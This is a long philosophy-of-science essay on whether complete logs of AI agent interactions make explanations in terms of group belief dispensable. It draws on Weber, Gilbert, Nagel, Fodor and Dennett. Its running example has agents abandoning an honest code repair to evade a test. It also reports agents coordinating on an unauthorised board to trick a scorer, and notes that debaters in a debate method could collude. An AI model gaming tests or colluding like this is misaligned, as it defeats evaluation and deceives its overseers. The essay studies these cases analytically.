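# Do complete logs of AI agent interactions make collective-level explanation dispensable?

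## The question and the terms it needs

A collective-level explanation explains an event by citing something that belongs to a group: its belief, its plan, a convention among its members, or the share of members who have adopted a practice. Historians and economists routinely use such explanations ("the government called an early election because it expected to win"), and philosophers and social scientists have argued for more than a century about whether these explanations are dispensable. Groups of AI agents are a new case for this argument because engineers can record far more about these agents than anyone has ever known about the members of a parliament or a firm.

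Suppose twenty agents are exchanging messages as they try to repair a program, but an automatic test keeps rejecting their repairs. After some hours, most of them stop working on the program and start looking for a way around the test. An engineer writes, "The group believed the test was rigged, so it gave up on passing it honestly." A colleague objects that she doesn't need to mention what the group believed, because she has logs of every message, the step at which agent 7 first wrote that the test looked wrong, and everything each agent did next. He thinks "the group believed" is an abbreviation that anyone with enough patience could replace with the log entries.

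Investigators already write this way about real agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each in its own closed-off computing environment, used a message board that nobody had authorised. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) later described agents as having coordinated efforts "to trick the scorer into accepting cheats". "Coordinated" might mean that many agents each did something similar, or that they did one thing together.

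### Agents and their records

In this report, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with tools and a memory, to carry out a task. A surrounding program gives the model its instructions and the history so far. The model writes some reasoning and sometimes a request to use a tool, for example to search the web, run a command on a computer or send a message to another agent. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the history and runs the model again. The memory may be just a file of notes that the agent can read later. A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds to any input. Two agents can share the same weights, in which case they differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and done so far.

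A transcript records one agent's inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and outputs during a run. It does not include the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes between input and output. Anyone with the weights and the exact inputs can in principle recompute the activations, and can also restart an agent from a saved point with one message removed to see what it does instead. A complete log is an idealized record of every message, memory state, tool call and internal computation of every agent, together with the weights.

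Human committees have no comparable log. They leave minutes, emails, votes and whatever their members later recall or admit to. The members' private thoughts and neural states go unrecorded, and no historian can rerun a meeting with one remark deleted. The claim that facts about individuals would suffice to explain what a group does has therefore always been a claim about what is possible in principle for human groups, but engineers can at least begin to test it on AI agents.

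Even in a complete log, the agents' beliefs are not labelled. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents update, store and pass on beliefs through retrieval, memory, tools and messages, and proposes a system that writes those beliefs into an explicit structure where people can trace and limit the changes. The proposal would have little point if ordinary logs already did this. Ordinary logs contain sentences and numbers, and a reader has to infer from them what an agent believed. Agent 7 may write "the test is rigged" because it has drawn that conclusion from the error messages, or because it is repeating what agent 4 posted a minute earlier. So the colleague who wants to replace "the group believed" with "agent 7 believed" would still be interpreting the log, but at the level of one agent.

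### Rock-bottom and half-way explanations

His objection is a version of methodological individualism, the view that only facts about individuals and their relations fully explain social events. Max Weber gave the doctrine its classic form in 1922. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, Weber accepted ordinary talk of states and companies planning and suffering losses, but he wanted sociologists to treat such bodies as the outcome of what individuals do, since only individuals act on motives that an observer can understand.

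The sharpest statement came from the philosopher J.W.N. Watkins in 1957, in a passage that Lukes (1968) quotes at length and then attacks in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*. Watkins allowed for "half-way" explanations, which account for one large-scale phenomenon by another; his example was inflation and full employment. But he held that we reach a "rock-bottom" explanation only when we have deduced the large-scale phenomenon from statements about the "dispositions, beliefs, resources and inter-relations of individuals". By this standard, the engineer's sentence about her twenty agents is half-way. It may be true and useful, but nobody has yet deduced what it describes from statements about the individual agents.

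A log supplies premises for that deduction, but someone must still work out which entries made a difference and what general tendencies connect them to the outcome. It also supplies much more detail about individuals than Watkins wanted, since he accepted explanations that left them anonymous and cited only typical dispositions. *Holism and Individualism in History and Social Science* gives the example of a rise in a stock's price. We explain it by dispositions that most stockholders presumably share, without learning each one's motives, much as a physicist explains the temperature of a gas without following any particular molecule.

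Individualists have been vague about whether relations between individuals belong in the base of the explanation. Watkins explicitly includes "inter-relations". Other definitions mention only the properties, goals and beliefs of individuals, and leave open whether a relation counts as a property. Hodgson, in *Meanings of Methodological Individualism*, argues that this matters a great deal because nobody has yet explained a social phenomenon from individuals alone. Even models of market exchange presuppose communication and property rights. He says that including relations in the base also brings in social structure, which makes the name "individualism" look one-sided.

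An account of AI agents should include the relations between them, because a message is a relation between a sender and its readers, and a log without messages would contain only unconnected runs. The fair version of the colleague's objection therefore includes relations. This makes his position far more plausible but also less striking, since a message board and the pattern of who reads it are a good part of what people mean by a group.

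If smaller parts always gave better explanations, we should explain agents by their activations, and activations by the electronics that produce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* presents this regress as a standard argument against preferring explanations in terms of individuals just because individuals are smaller. Weber's answer was that beliefs and motives exist only at the level of persons. Watkins had more trouble answering it, because his teacher Karl Popper had denied that understanding motives plays any special part in social science.

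Someone who takes Weber's line about AI has to say that individual agents have beliefs and goals but groups of agents do not. This is hard to defend if the same definition of agency can cover both. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on the two together. The definition is not restricted to single persons or single machines. List thinks that firms and states meet it, but that workers who merely go on strike together do not. An individualist can reject the definition as too thin, but may then lose the best reason for ascribing beliefs to agent 7.

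### Two ways for a group to believe something

The engineer and her colleague may be quarrelling partly because her sentence is ambiguous. Margaret Gilbert's *Modelling collective belief* (1987) distinguishes summative accounts of group belief, on which a group believes something only if most of its members do, from non-summative accounts, which don't require this. On the simplest summative account, "the group believes p" means only that all or most members believe p.

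Roelofs's *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups* gives an example of each. When we say that the people in a park believed it was going to rain and so ran under the gazebo, we mean that each of them believed it and each of them ran. A court, by contrast, may itself believe that the defendant committed the act, want to punish such acts harshly, and impose a harsh sentence, even though most of the judges do not hold all of those attitudes.

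The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* retells Gilbert's best-known argument against summing. A company sets up one committee on its dress code and another on its new telephones, and by chance they have exactly the same members. Every member thinks that spandex is unsuitable for the office, and everyone knows that the others think so. The dress code committee may well believe that spandex is unsuitable, but the telephone committee seems to have no view. If so, two groups can have the same members with the same beliefs and still have different attitudes, and counting the members who hold each belief can't distinguish the groups.

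The court example counts more strongly against the summative reading than against the colleague. An engineer who had extracted the beliefs of all twenty agents would still not know what each team believed. But the log would also show which team had discussed what, in which channel and for which task, and those facts might settle the question. Gilbert's positive account holds that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body, with a right to rebuke anyone who violates the commitment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, critics reply that this describes what a group accepts for its purposes, not what it believes. Whether language models can make such commitments is a separate question, and the court example does not depend on the answer.

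The park example also shows that outward behaviour may not be enough to tell whether people are acting together. John Searle, who devised the example, imagined the same people making the same run for shelter as dancers in an outdoor performance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* notes that a list of who ran where would be identical in both cases, yet only the dancers are doing something together. Searle attributed the difference to their intentions. Twenty agents with the same weights could all conclude that a test is rigged because each met the same error message, and they would then resemble the picnickers. If they had instead persuaded each other that it was rigged and divided up the work of evading it, they would be closer to the dancers. Their final actions might look alike in both cases, so the difference would have to show in their messages and reasoning, or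 in their internal states.

Whether AI agents are acting separately or as a single agent can matter a good deal to an engineer. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) examines when language-model agents, each with its own prompt, context and objectives, act as if they were a single agent with one goal. One of its examples is debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. The method relies on the debaters being real opponents. If they collude, they may in effect form one agent that aims at something other than the truth.

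### Four things "dispensable" can mean

A description is dispensable if people can drop it without loss, and everything depends on the loss in question. The colleague's objection runs together at least four claims:

1. Translation: every statement about the group means the same as some statement about its members.
2. Derivation: every true statement about the group follows from the complete log.
3. Explanation: once an account in terms of single agents is available, statements about the group explain nothing further.
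4. Practice: nobody needs statements about the group in order to understand or manage what the agents do.

Translation and derivation both concern a loss of facts, but either can be possible without the other. On the summative reading, "the group wrongly believed that the test was rigged" translates as "most of the agents believed that the test was rigged, and it was not". Yet this sentence need not follow from even a complete log of the agents, because whether the test was rigged is a fact about the test, and the log contains only what the agents saw of it.

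The reverse happens more often. Lukes points out that statements about an army are true only because other statements about soldiers are true, yet the two kinds of statement do not mean the same thing. The philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum made a similar point in 1955, using the example of a bank teller. Defining a teller requires the concept of a bank, defining a bank requires legal tender and contracts, and the definitions never reach a description of individuals that leaves out institutions. Few defenders of group explanations today rest their case on this argument, and it need not trouble individualists. *The Palgrave Handbook of Methodological Individualism* observes that Weber and the economist Carl Menger used social terms freely and never proposed to purge them. But an individualist who wants derivation does need bridge laws, which are statements that link each group term to terms in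 the detailed record. These are hard to write when many different arrangements of members can produce the same group belief.

Even if the derivation succeeds, the group description may still explain something. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit compare two explanations of a rise in crime. The first is that particular people lost their jobs, grew frustrated and turned to theft. The second is that unemployment rose, which implies that others would have turned to crime if these people had not. In the case of the twenty agents, the log might show that the whole affair began with agent 7's message. The engineer might answer that so many agents distrusted the test by then that another would have posted much the same thing within the hour.

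The colleague has a reply that Jackson and Pettit did not have to face. With the weights and the saved inputs, he can delete agent 7's message and run everything again. If agent 12 still posts the same complaint, he has learned from the agents alone what the group explanation was supposed to add. The engineer can respond that one rerun shows only what happens without that message. To say what all the reruns have in common, the colleague will probably write a statement about the group, such as "whenever most of the agents distrust the test". Whether that statement explains his results or is only a convenient label for them is one of the cruxes of the dispute. For List, more than wording is at stake, because he argues that if we cannot explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think it is one.

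Finally, the claim about explanation could be true while the claim about practice is false. Even if "the group believed the test was rigged" only summarizes an agent-by-agent account, a manager with one afternoon to decide whether to shut the system down cannot read twenty transcripts of several thousand steps each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on holism credits a similar argument to the philosopher Jones, who noted that group explanations are sometimes easier to establish and to teach. An individualist may grant all of this and regard it as a fact about readers, with no bearing on what explains what.

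Records are complete or nearly complete for a gas, a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change by a fixed rule) and a microprocessor with every signal recorded. These cases test whether anyone can derive the higher-level description, and whether a reader who has every detail can still miss a pattern. The cases with language models, from a panel of three voting agents to the July 2026 incident, test whether an explanation that refers only to individual agents is incomplete, whether people can follow a log without group terms, and how much is missing from a real log.

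## A gas and its temperature: what it takes to derive one description from another

The kinetic theory of gases is the standard example of successfully deriving a large-scale description from a small-scale one. In thermodynamics, physicists can describe a tank of nitrogen by its pressure, volume and temperature without having to mention molecules. In the kinetic theory, they treat the gas as an enormous number of molecules that move and collide according to Newton's laws. Suppose someone had a record of every molecule's position and velocity, the counterpart of a complete log of AI agents. Would the temperature follow from that record?

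Philosophers usually start from Ernest Nagel's account of such derivations, on which the record alone would not be enough. *The Structure of Science* (1961) calls a derivation of this kind a reduction and sets two formal conditions for it. Derivability requires that the laws of the reduced theory follow logically from the reducing theory, together with any assumptions scientists add. Connectability requires an added assumption, called a bridge law, to link each term found only in the reduced theory to terms in the reducing theory. A bridge law is needed because, apart from trivial exceptions, the conclusion of a valid deduction can't contain a descriptive term that is missing from the premises. Newton's mechanics has terms for mass, force and velocity but none for temperature, so a statement about temperature can't be derived from it without a bridge law.

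### From collisions to temperature

The Boyle-Charles law is pV = NkT, where p is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, N the number of molecules, T the absolute temperature in kelvins and k Boltzmann's constant. To derive it from the mechanics of the molecules, physicists assume that the molecules are perfectly elastic, are tiny compared with the distances between them, and exert forces only on impact. Since nobody can measure each molecule, they also make a statistical assumption, roughly that a molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the container and to be moving in any direction. Someone with a full record of one tank could check the statistical assumption for that tank at one moment, but she would still need to assume it for the other tanks the law covers.

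Tešić, in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*, works through the derivation as an illustration of Nagel's approach. A simpler textbook route to the same equations follows one molecule of mass m in a cubical box with sides of length L:

1. The molecule hits a wall at speed vₓ and bounces straight back, so its momentum changes by 2mvₓ.
2. It hits the same wall again after crossing the box and returning, which takes a time of 2L/vₓ. The average force on the wall is the momentum change divided by this time, or mvₓ²/L.
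3. Pressure is force divided by area, and the wall's area is L². One molecule therefore contributes mvₓ²/L³, which is mvₓ²/V. All N molecules together give p = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/V, where the angle brackets mean an average over the molecules.
4. No direction is special, so the average of vₓ² is one third of the average of v², the square of the full speed. Hence pV = (1/3)Nm⟨v²⟩.

The derivation so far uses only mechanics. The Boyle-Charles law has the same left-hand side, pV, but has NkT on the right. The two equations agree if (1/3)m⟨v²⟩ = kT. A molecule's kinetic energy is ½mv², so this means that the mean kinetic energy of the molecules is (3/2)kT. This is the bridge law, and physicists must add it to the mechanics to derive the Boyle-Charles law, because the mechanics alone relates pV to kinetic energy and not to temperature.

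The bridge law also lets us calculate molecular energies and speeds from a gas's temperature. A nitrogen molecule has a mass of about 4.65 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms. At 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room, its mean kinetic energy is about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules and its root-mean-square speed, √(3kT/m), is about 517 metres per second. Helium atoms are much lighter, and their root-mean-square speed at the same temperature is about 1,370 metres per second. Two gases at the same temperature can therefore have very different molecular speeds, but they have the same mean kinetic energy.

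### What kind of claim a bridge law is

Nagel considered whether a bridge law states a connection of meaning, a convention, or a factual claim. He ruled out a connection of meaning for the law linking temperature to the mean kinetic energy of molecules, because people who say their milk is at 10 degrees are not talking about molecular energies and may never have heard of them. He thought that whether the law is a convention or a factual claim depends on how physicists set out the theory. If this law is their only connection between molecules and laboratory measurements, they can't test it and it works as a definition. If they have already connected other molecular quantities to viscosity and the flow of heat, they can calculate the mean kinetic energy from those and check whether it is proportional to temperature.

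Tešić, following the physicist Richard Feynman, gives a physical reason to expect mean kinetic energy to correspond to temperature. When a frictionless sliding piston separates two gases in a container, molecules on both sides keep hitting it, and it transfers energy from one gas to the other until their mean kinetic energies are equal. Temperatures also become equal when two bodies stay in contact for long enough. So mean kinetic energy behaves like temperature in a situation that has nothing to do with the Boyle-Charles law.

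Such independent support matters a great deal. Nagel said that if physicists could derive only the Boyle-Charles law, most of them would think they had achieved nothing significant, since they would have brought in the bridge law just to get that result. But they also derived van der Waals' law, which fits real gases better, by allowing for the size of molecules and the attraction between them. And they could calculate the number of molecules in a given volume of gas from heat measurements, from the jiggling of small particles in a fluid and from the structure of crystals, and the answers agreed.

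Nagel also concluded that knowing the position and momentum of every particle, and all the forces, is not enough to deduce statements about temperature, because such statements do not follow logically from premises that never mention it. He therefore rejected Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea that an intelligence with this complete record could foretell the future in every detail. The philosopher C.D. Broad had made a similar claim about a mathematical archangel who knows the microscopic structure of ammonia but cannot predict its smell. Broad took this to reveal something about smells, but Nagel considered it a truism about deduction, which applies equally to the magnetism of a clock if the premises are purely mechanical.

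So the missing step does not show that temperature is something over and above the molecules. *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* (Esfeld, Sachse and Soom, 2011) uses supervenience to make the general point. Supervenience means that the large-scale facts cannot differ unless some small-scale facts do. According to the paper, where this holds, all truths about the large scale are derivable from truths about the small scale, but the derivation may require principles that people can establish only through experience.

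### Reduction and elimination

Physicists still measure temperature, and the derivation explains why the law connecting it to pressure and volume holds. This example doesn't support the engineer's colleague, who may hope that a successful derivation would entitle him to drop "the group believed the test was rigged". Nagel expected that if physiologists worked out the exact conditions under which headaches occur, they would have explained headaches, and nobody would conclude that headaches are an illusion. Tešić notes that identifying light with electromagnetic waves left physicists with one class of things where they had counted two, but did not remove light from the world.

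A derivation commits anyone who accepts its premises to its conclusion. If the mechanics, the added assumptions and the bridge law are all true, the gas law must be true as well.

Elimination looks different. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped from burning things, and physicists explained heat by caloric, a weightless fluid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* treats both as cases of a new theory replacing an old one. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the observations, but nothing in it could be identified with phlogiston.

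The log of the twenty agents may show that most of them came to distrust the test and changed their plans for that reason. A derivation would then confirm the engineer's sentence. But the log may instead show that they gave up on honest repairs because their prompts told them to save time, and that distrust played no part. The group's belief would then be like phlogiston, and she should drop the sentence because it is false.

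The colleague might answer that we should drop even a true statement once nobody needs it to explain anything. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, thinks this misapplies inference to the best explanation, which is a way of choosing between competing hypotheses by accepting the one that best explains the evidence. If the group's belief consists in certain states of the agents, the accounts of the group and of the agents don't compete, and the evidence may support both. Sober's argument is a good reason not to reject the group statement as false or unfounded, but it leaves open whether an explanation has to include it.

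### Laws that come out slightly wrong

Even the textbook cases rarely meet Nagel's conditions exactly. Under Galileo's law, a body falling near the earth's surface has constant acceleration. Newton's theory implies that the acceleration increases as the body gets closer to the earth's centre. The increase is only about three parts in 100,000 over a fall of 100 metres, but it still contradicts Galileo's law, so the law does not follow deductively from Newton's theory. Nagel replied in 1970 that scientists can include approximations among the added assumptions.

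Kenneth Schaffner proposed a more explicit amendment in 1967, in which scientists derive a corrected version of the old law. The corrected law has to be strongly analogous to the original, predict more accurately in almost all cases, and show why the original was wrong and why it worked so well. In *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010) defend a version of this as the right analysis of how one theory reduces to another, and argue that its supposed difficulties either disappear on inspection or are real philosophical questions that don't refute it. On their version, as Tešić describes it, scientists derive a special case of the detailed theory, use bridge laws to translate it, and then compare the result with the old law. The bridge laws are factual claims, and scientists may reasonably differ in how confident they are in them.

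"Strongly analogous" is vague, and Tešić reports that the three later tightened it by requiring the corrected law to share all the essential terms of the old one and to fit the evidence at least as well. The three count the second law of thermodynamics, under which entropy never decreases in an isolated system, as a successful reduction, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that Valente questioned this in 2021.

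This amendment makes derivation a more reasonable demand for groups of agents. The engineer's sentence might be a rough version of "fourteen of the twenty agents came to distrust the test within three hours, and the others followed their lead". If this more precise claim follows from the log and the right bridge law, and shows why her sentence was a fair description, the colleague can't object that she was not exactly right.

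### Gresham's law and the word "or"

A more serious objection is that suitable bridge laws may not exist. *Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974) gives the example of Gresham's law, the rule in economics that bad money drives out good. Fodor accepts that every monetary exchange is a physical event. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills and some a signed cheque, and a physical description covering them all would be a long, unsystematic list joined by "or". The physical differences are also irrelevant to whether Gresham's law is true. Philosophers call it multiple realization when many different detailed states can produce the same higher-level state.

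Fodor admits that an immortal physicist interested in economics might, after history ended, find a physical predicate that had in fact applied to every monetary exchange and to nothing else. But only checking the cases one by one could convince us of the match, and a bridge law must also cover monetary systems that could have existed but didn't. Fodor also denies that joining two laws with "or" makes a third. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat, but he doesn't think it is a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat.

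Fodor even considers a case close to having a complete log. He argues that if brains were on the outside and easy to observe, we still wouldn't know what to look for, because we lack a theory that sorts neural events into psychological kinds. This is his reply to people who think that psychology exists only because brains are hard to observe, and that scientists would otherwise do neurology instead. He also makes the stronger claim that the kinds psychology needs may not be kinds that neurology recognises. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, observes that Fodor wavers between treating the independence of such sciences as a fact about our knowledge and as a fact about the world. The difference matters for AI agents because better recording and better theories might remove an obstacle in our knowledge, but they would not change which kinds the world contains.

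Sober replies that the list joined by "or" may be all a reductionist needs. Suppose a higher-level state P occurs exactly when one of the detailed states A₁, A₂ and so on occurs, and another higher-level state Q occurs exactly when one of B₁, B₂ and so on does. If, by law, each A leads to the corresponding B, it follows that P leads to Q. Sober sees no reason why the "or"s should stop this derivation from explaining the higher-level law. The law that water at a certain pressure boils above 100 degrees is also, in a way, a list, since it covers boiling at 101 degrees, at 102 degrees and so on. One can object that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, while the states on Fodor's list work in different ways. Sober accepts the difference but doesn't see why it should prevent a list from being a law.

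He also argues that details can improve an explanation. Suppose that agents who distrust a test because of their own error messages evade it 90% of the time, and that agents who only heard it was rigged evade it 50% of the time. If the two kinds are equally common, distrustful agents evade the test 70% of the time overall. That figure is correct, but it changes whenever the proportions do, and someone who knows where an agent's distrust came from can predict better. But if the complete state of the agents determines whether the group believes something, adding the group's belief to a full description of that state can't improve any prediction.

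General explanations show what different cases have in common, while detailed ones show how each case works, and Sober regards the choice between them as a matter of taste. He also mentions a newer argument that a list of detailed states doesn't even describe what those states have in common. For example, if asked what pineapples and prime numbers have in common, nobody would seriously answer that each is either a pineapple or a prime number. Sober thinks this argument changes the subject, because a list that fails to describe a pattern may still explain what happens.

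The gas example shows that one description can be derived from another even when a huge number of arrangements fit it. Vastly many molecular arrangements give nitrogen a temperature of 300 kelvins, but physicists don't need to list them, because they can calculate the mean kinetic energy of any arrangement, including one they haven't seen before. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* describes a similar early objection to Fodor's kind of argument: states that seem to have nothing in common may share a physical property after all. Physicists found such a property for gases, but it is an open question whether anyone can find one for money or group belief.

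### A bridge law for a group's belief

A bridge law for group belief would have roughly this form: for any group of agents, claim p and time t, the group believes p at t if and only if condition C holds. C could use only terms that apply to the complete log.

On the summative reading, C begins as "most members believe p". But "believe" is not a term of the log either, so the engineer also needs a bridge law linking an agent's activations and text to that agent's beliefs. Such a chain is logically acceptable, and Fodor describes reductionists as expecting to get from psychology to physics through neurology and biochemistry. On a non-summative reading, C has to mention relations among the agents, perhaps that p appears in a plan they all read and that they divide their work assuming p is true.

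To show that these twenty agents believed the test was rigged, the engineer needs only a sufficient condition that they met. She needs the full "if and only if" to derive a general law, such as that groups which believe their test is rigged stop trying to pass it honestly. This is because groups might also come to that belief in ways that a sufficient condition doesn't cover. Nagel makes the same point about one-way links in general.

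A record of every molecule in a gas contains no thermometer readings. Similarly, a complete log would let us check whether C holds in a given case, but not whether C is the right condition for group belief.

Someone therefore has to propose the bridge law. If the engineer defines "the group believes p" as "more than half the agents believe p", her derivation is easy, but she has tested nothing and may no longer be explaining what "the group believes p" originally meant. To treat the link as a factual claim, she needs a separate way to tell what a group believes, as thermometers provided for heat. She might ask the group for a joint answer, or see whether it returns to honest repairs after seeing proof that the test is fair. She could then check C against many groups, including ones she had not used to formulate it. Rerunning agents from saved points would give her more cases. Her evidence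 would still be a comparison across many runs, which even a perfect log of one run can't provide.

A bridge law has to cover new and hypothetical cases, so a list of past cases can't replace one. Suppose the colleague collects every log state in which a group has so far counted as believing that its test was rigged, and says that a group has this belief whenever it is in one of those states. Someone would already have to judge which states count before he could compile the list, and the list doesn't cover the next group, whose messages will differ in some detail. It also doesn't show whether the belief would have been the same if agent 12 had raised the alarm instead of agent 7.

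He could follow Sober and insist on a list of all possible states. For digital agents with limited memories, this list is finite, so it exists in principle. But a single history of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms. Nobody could write out that list, and anyone with a rule for generating it would have found C and wouldn't need the list anymore.

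A more modest aim is a bridge law for one kind of system, such as groups of agents that share the same weights and use one message board. Sober discusses a parallel suggestion, that scientists might reduce human pain without reducing pain in general. He accepts that this would be a reduction of human pain but says it would not settle the wider question. Some group terms are also much easier than belief to connect to terms for individual agents. Different combinations of votes can produce the same decision in a panel of three voting agents, but the voting rule determines which ones do. Researchers have derived a group-level result for language models that settle on a shared word. The group-level quantity in that case is the share of agents using the word, which can be found by counting.

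## The Game of Life and Dennett's Martians: patterns that a complete record can leave unseen

Nobody can record every molecule in a tank of gas, but anyone with a computer can have a complete record of the Game of Life. The mathematician John Conway devised this cellular automaton, which is hardly a game, since nobody makes a move after choosing the starting arrangement. Each cell of a square grid is either on or off and has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. All the cells change together, step by step, under one rule:

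- A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is.
- A cell with exactly three neighbours on is on at the next step.
- Any other cell is off at the next step.

Suppose three cells in a row are on and every other cell in the grid is off. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it turns off. The cells directly above and below the middle one each have three neighbours on, so they turn on. The row has become a column, and one step later it will be a row again.

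In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) treats the Game of Life as a toy world where Laplace's perfect foresight is possible, because anyone who knows the rule and the present state can work out every later state with certainty. Nothing is hidden, since a cell's only property is being on or off. If someone with all this information can still miss something, a complete log of AI agents may not be enough to understand the agents.

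### A glider in 18 bits

Some arrangements of cells travel across the grid. The simplest is the glider, which has five cells on: three in a row, a fourth directly above the right-hand end of the row, and a fifth one row higher, above the middle. The shape changes at each step, but after four steps the original reappears one cell down and one cell to the right.

Suppose that a grid of 100 by 100 cells contains only one glider, and that opposite edges join, so that a glider leaving on one side returns on the other. A record of every cell takes 10,000 bits. Someone who knows about gliders can describe the same grid in 18 bits: 7 for the row, 7 for the column, 2 for the phase (which of its four successive shapes the glider has) and 2 for which of the four diagonal directions it is travelling in.

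Only part of this saving comes from the concept of a glider. Since almost every cell is off, listing the five that are on, at 14 bits each, would take just 70 bits. The concept helps much more with prediction. Applying the rule to every cell for 1,000 steps takes 10 million updates. Someone who knows about gliders can divide 1,000 by 4 and conclude that this one will have moved 250 cells diagonally. That is two and a half times round the grid, so it will be 50 rows and 50 columns from where it started.

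The short description works only while nothing gets in the glider's way. When two gliders collide, they may destroy each other or leave debris behind, depending on how they are aligned. An observer then has to track individual cells again, at least until the debris settles into shapes she recognises. She can handle some collisions by learning more shapes, such as the "eater", which destroys a glider in four steps and then regains its form. But Dennett notes that statements about gliders and eaters need qualifications such as "usually", while the rule for cells has no exceptions.

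The savings in effort can become enormous. Gliders, eaters and other shapes can in principle be combined into a universal computer, and William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing machine containing one would take about 10¹³ cells. With cells a millimetre wide, it would need a screen about three kilometres across. Dennett imagines such a machine playing chess against itself. Someone who knew only the rule for cells could predict every cell and have no idea that a game was going on. If they guessed that the machine was playing chess, they could often predict what would happen next by working out white's best move.

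### Bar codes and noise

Dennett turns this into a test for whether a pattern is real. He starts from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which a series is random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series itself. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is "more efficient than the bit map" (the list of every dot or cell), even if nobody has found that description.

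His main example is six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. He alternated ten black dots with ten white dots in every row, which produced vertical bars, and then added random noise, more to some pictures than to others. A bit map of one picture takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, a short description of the bars and a list of the exceptions, at 10 bits each, take little more than 90 bits.

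If a quarter of the dots are wrong, this method fails, because 225 exceptions at 10 bits each take 2,250 bits. When a proportion q of the dots is wrong, the most efficient code for the exceptions takes about 900 × H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). For a quarter, that is about 730 bits, still fewer than the bit map needs. For a half, it is 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing, and in Dennett's noisiest picture nobody could tell that there had ever been any bars.

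We often don't need an exact copy. "Bars with 25% noise" is a very short description and good enough for someone who doesn't care which dots are wrong. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones dismisses as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate much more for each bet. Both may get rich, and Dennett sees no need to say that only one of them has found the real pattern.

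We can make this trade between brevity and error precise by adding the length of a description to the number of bits needed to correct it. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest*, illustrates this with the string 0110111001101110, counting one bit for each error. Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits to specify and makes 10 errors, for a total of 12. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 bits and makes 2 errors, for a total of 10. Copying out the string takes 16 bits. (Repeating "01101110" twice would be better than any of these, with 8 bits and no errors.) The ranking depends on how many bits we count for each error. If we count 4, which is what it takes to say where in the string an error occurs, the first description totals 42 bits and the second totals 16, the same as copying.

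The sentence "the group believed the test was rigged" likewise trades detail for brevity. If fourteen of the twenty agents distrusted the test, it leaves out six exceptions. This may not matter to an engineer deciding whether to repair the test, but it matters a great deal if she wants to find the agents that are still working honestly.

### The stockbroker and the Martians

Dennett developed these ideas to defend a view about beliefs. *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett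 holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively this way really has beliefs.

This may seem far too generous, since a lectern stays where it is, just as it would if it wanted to be there. Dennett replies that we learn nothing new about the lectern by taking the intentional stance toward it. By the same standard, an engineer who ascribes a belief to a group only after seeing everything it did has not yet shown much. She needs to use that belief to predict something, and this also applies to the 1,200 agents of July 2026.

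The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. Suppose some Martians are so good at physics that they can predict the stock market from the motions of particles. They would have no use for the intentional stance. It might then seem that we have beliefs only from the point of view of observers who are not clever enough to do without that stance.

Dennett answers with the example of a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians predict exactly how his fingers will move and his vocal cords will vibrate. But he could have dialled with another finger or used other words, or a colleague could have called instead, and the market would have gone on in the same way. If the Martians don't realise this, Dennett says, they have missed a real pattern. We can set out his argument as follows:

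1. The Martians can predict every physical movement that will actually occur.
2. Many other movements would also have placed the order and had much the same effect on the market.
3. Premise 2 is an objective fact, whether or not anyone notices it.
4. Someone could predict every actual movement without realising that premise 2 is true.
5. Therefore, someone could predict every actual movement and still miss an objective fact.

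The conclusion follows, and the premises are plausible. It applies directly to logs, because even a perfect record of one run contains only what happened in that run. But it doesn't show that the Martians are unable to work out the fact they miss. They know both the laws of physics and the particles' positions, so they could change one finger movement in their calculations and see what followed. With unlimited computing power, they could do this for every possible movement. The engineer's colleague can do something similar on a small scale, since he has the weights and can restart the agents with a message changed.

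### Which differences count

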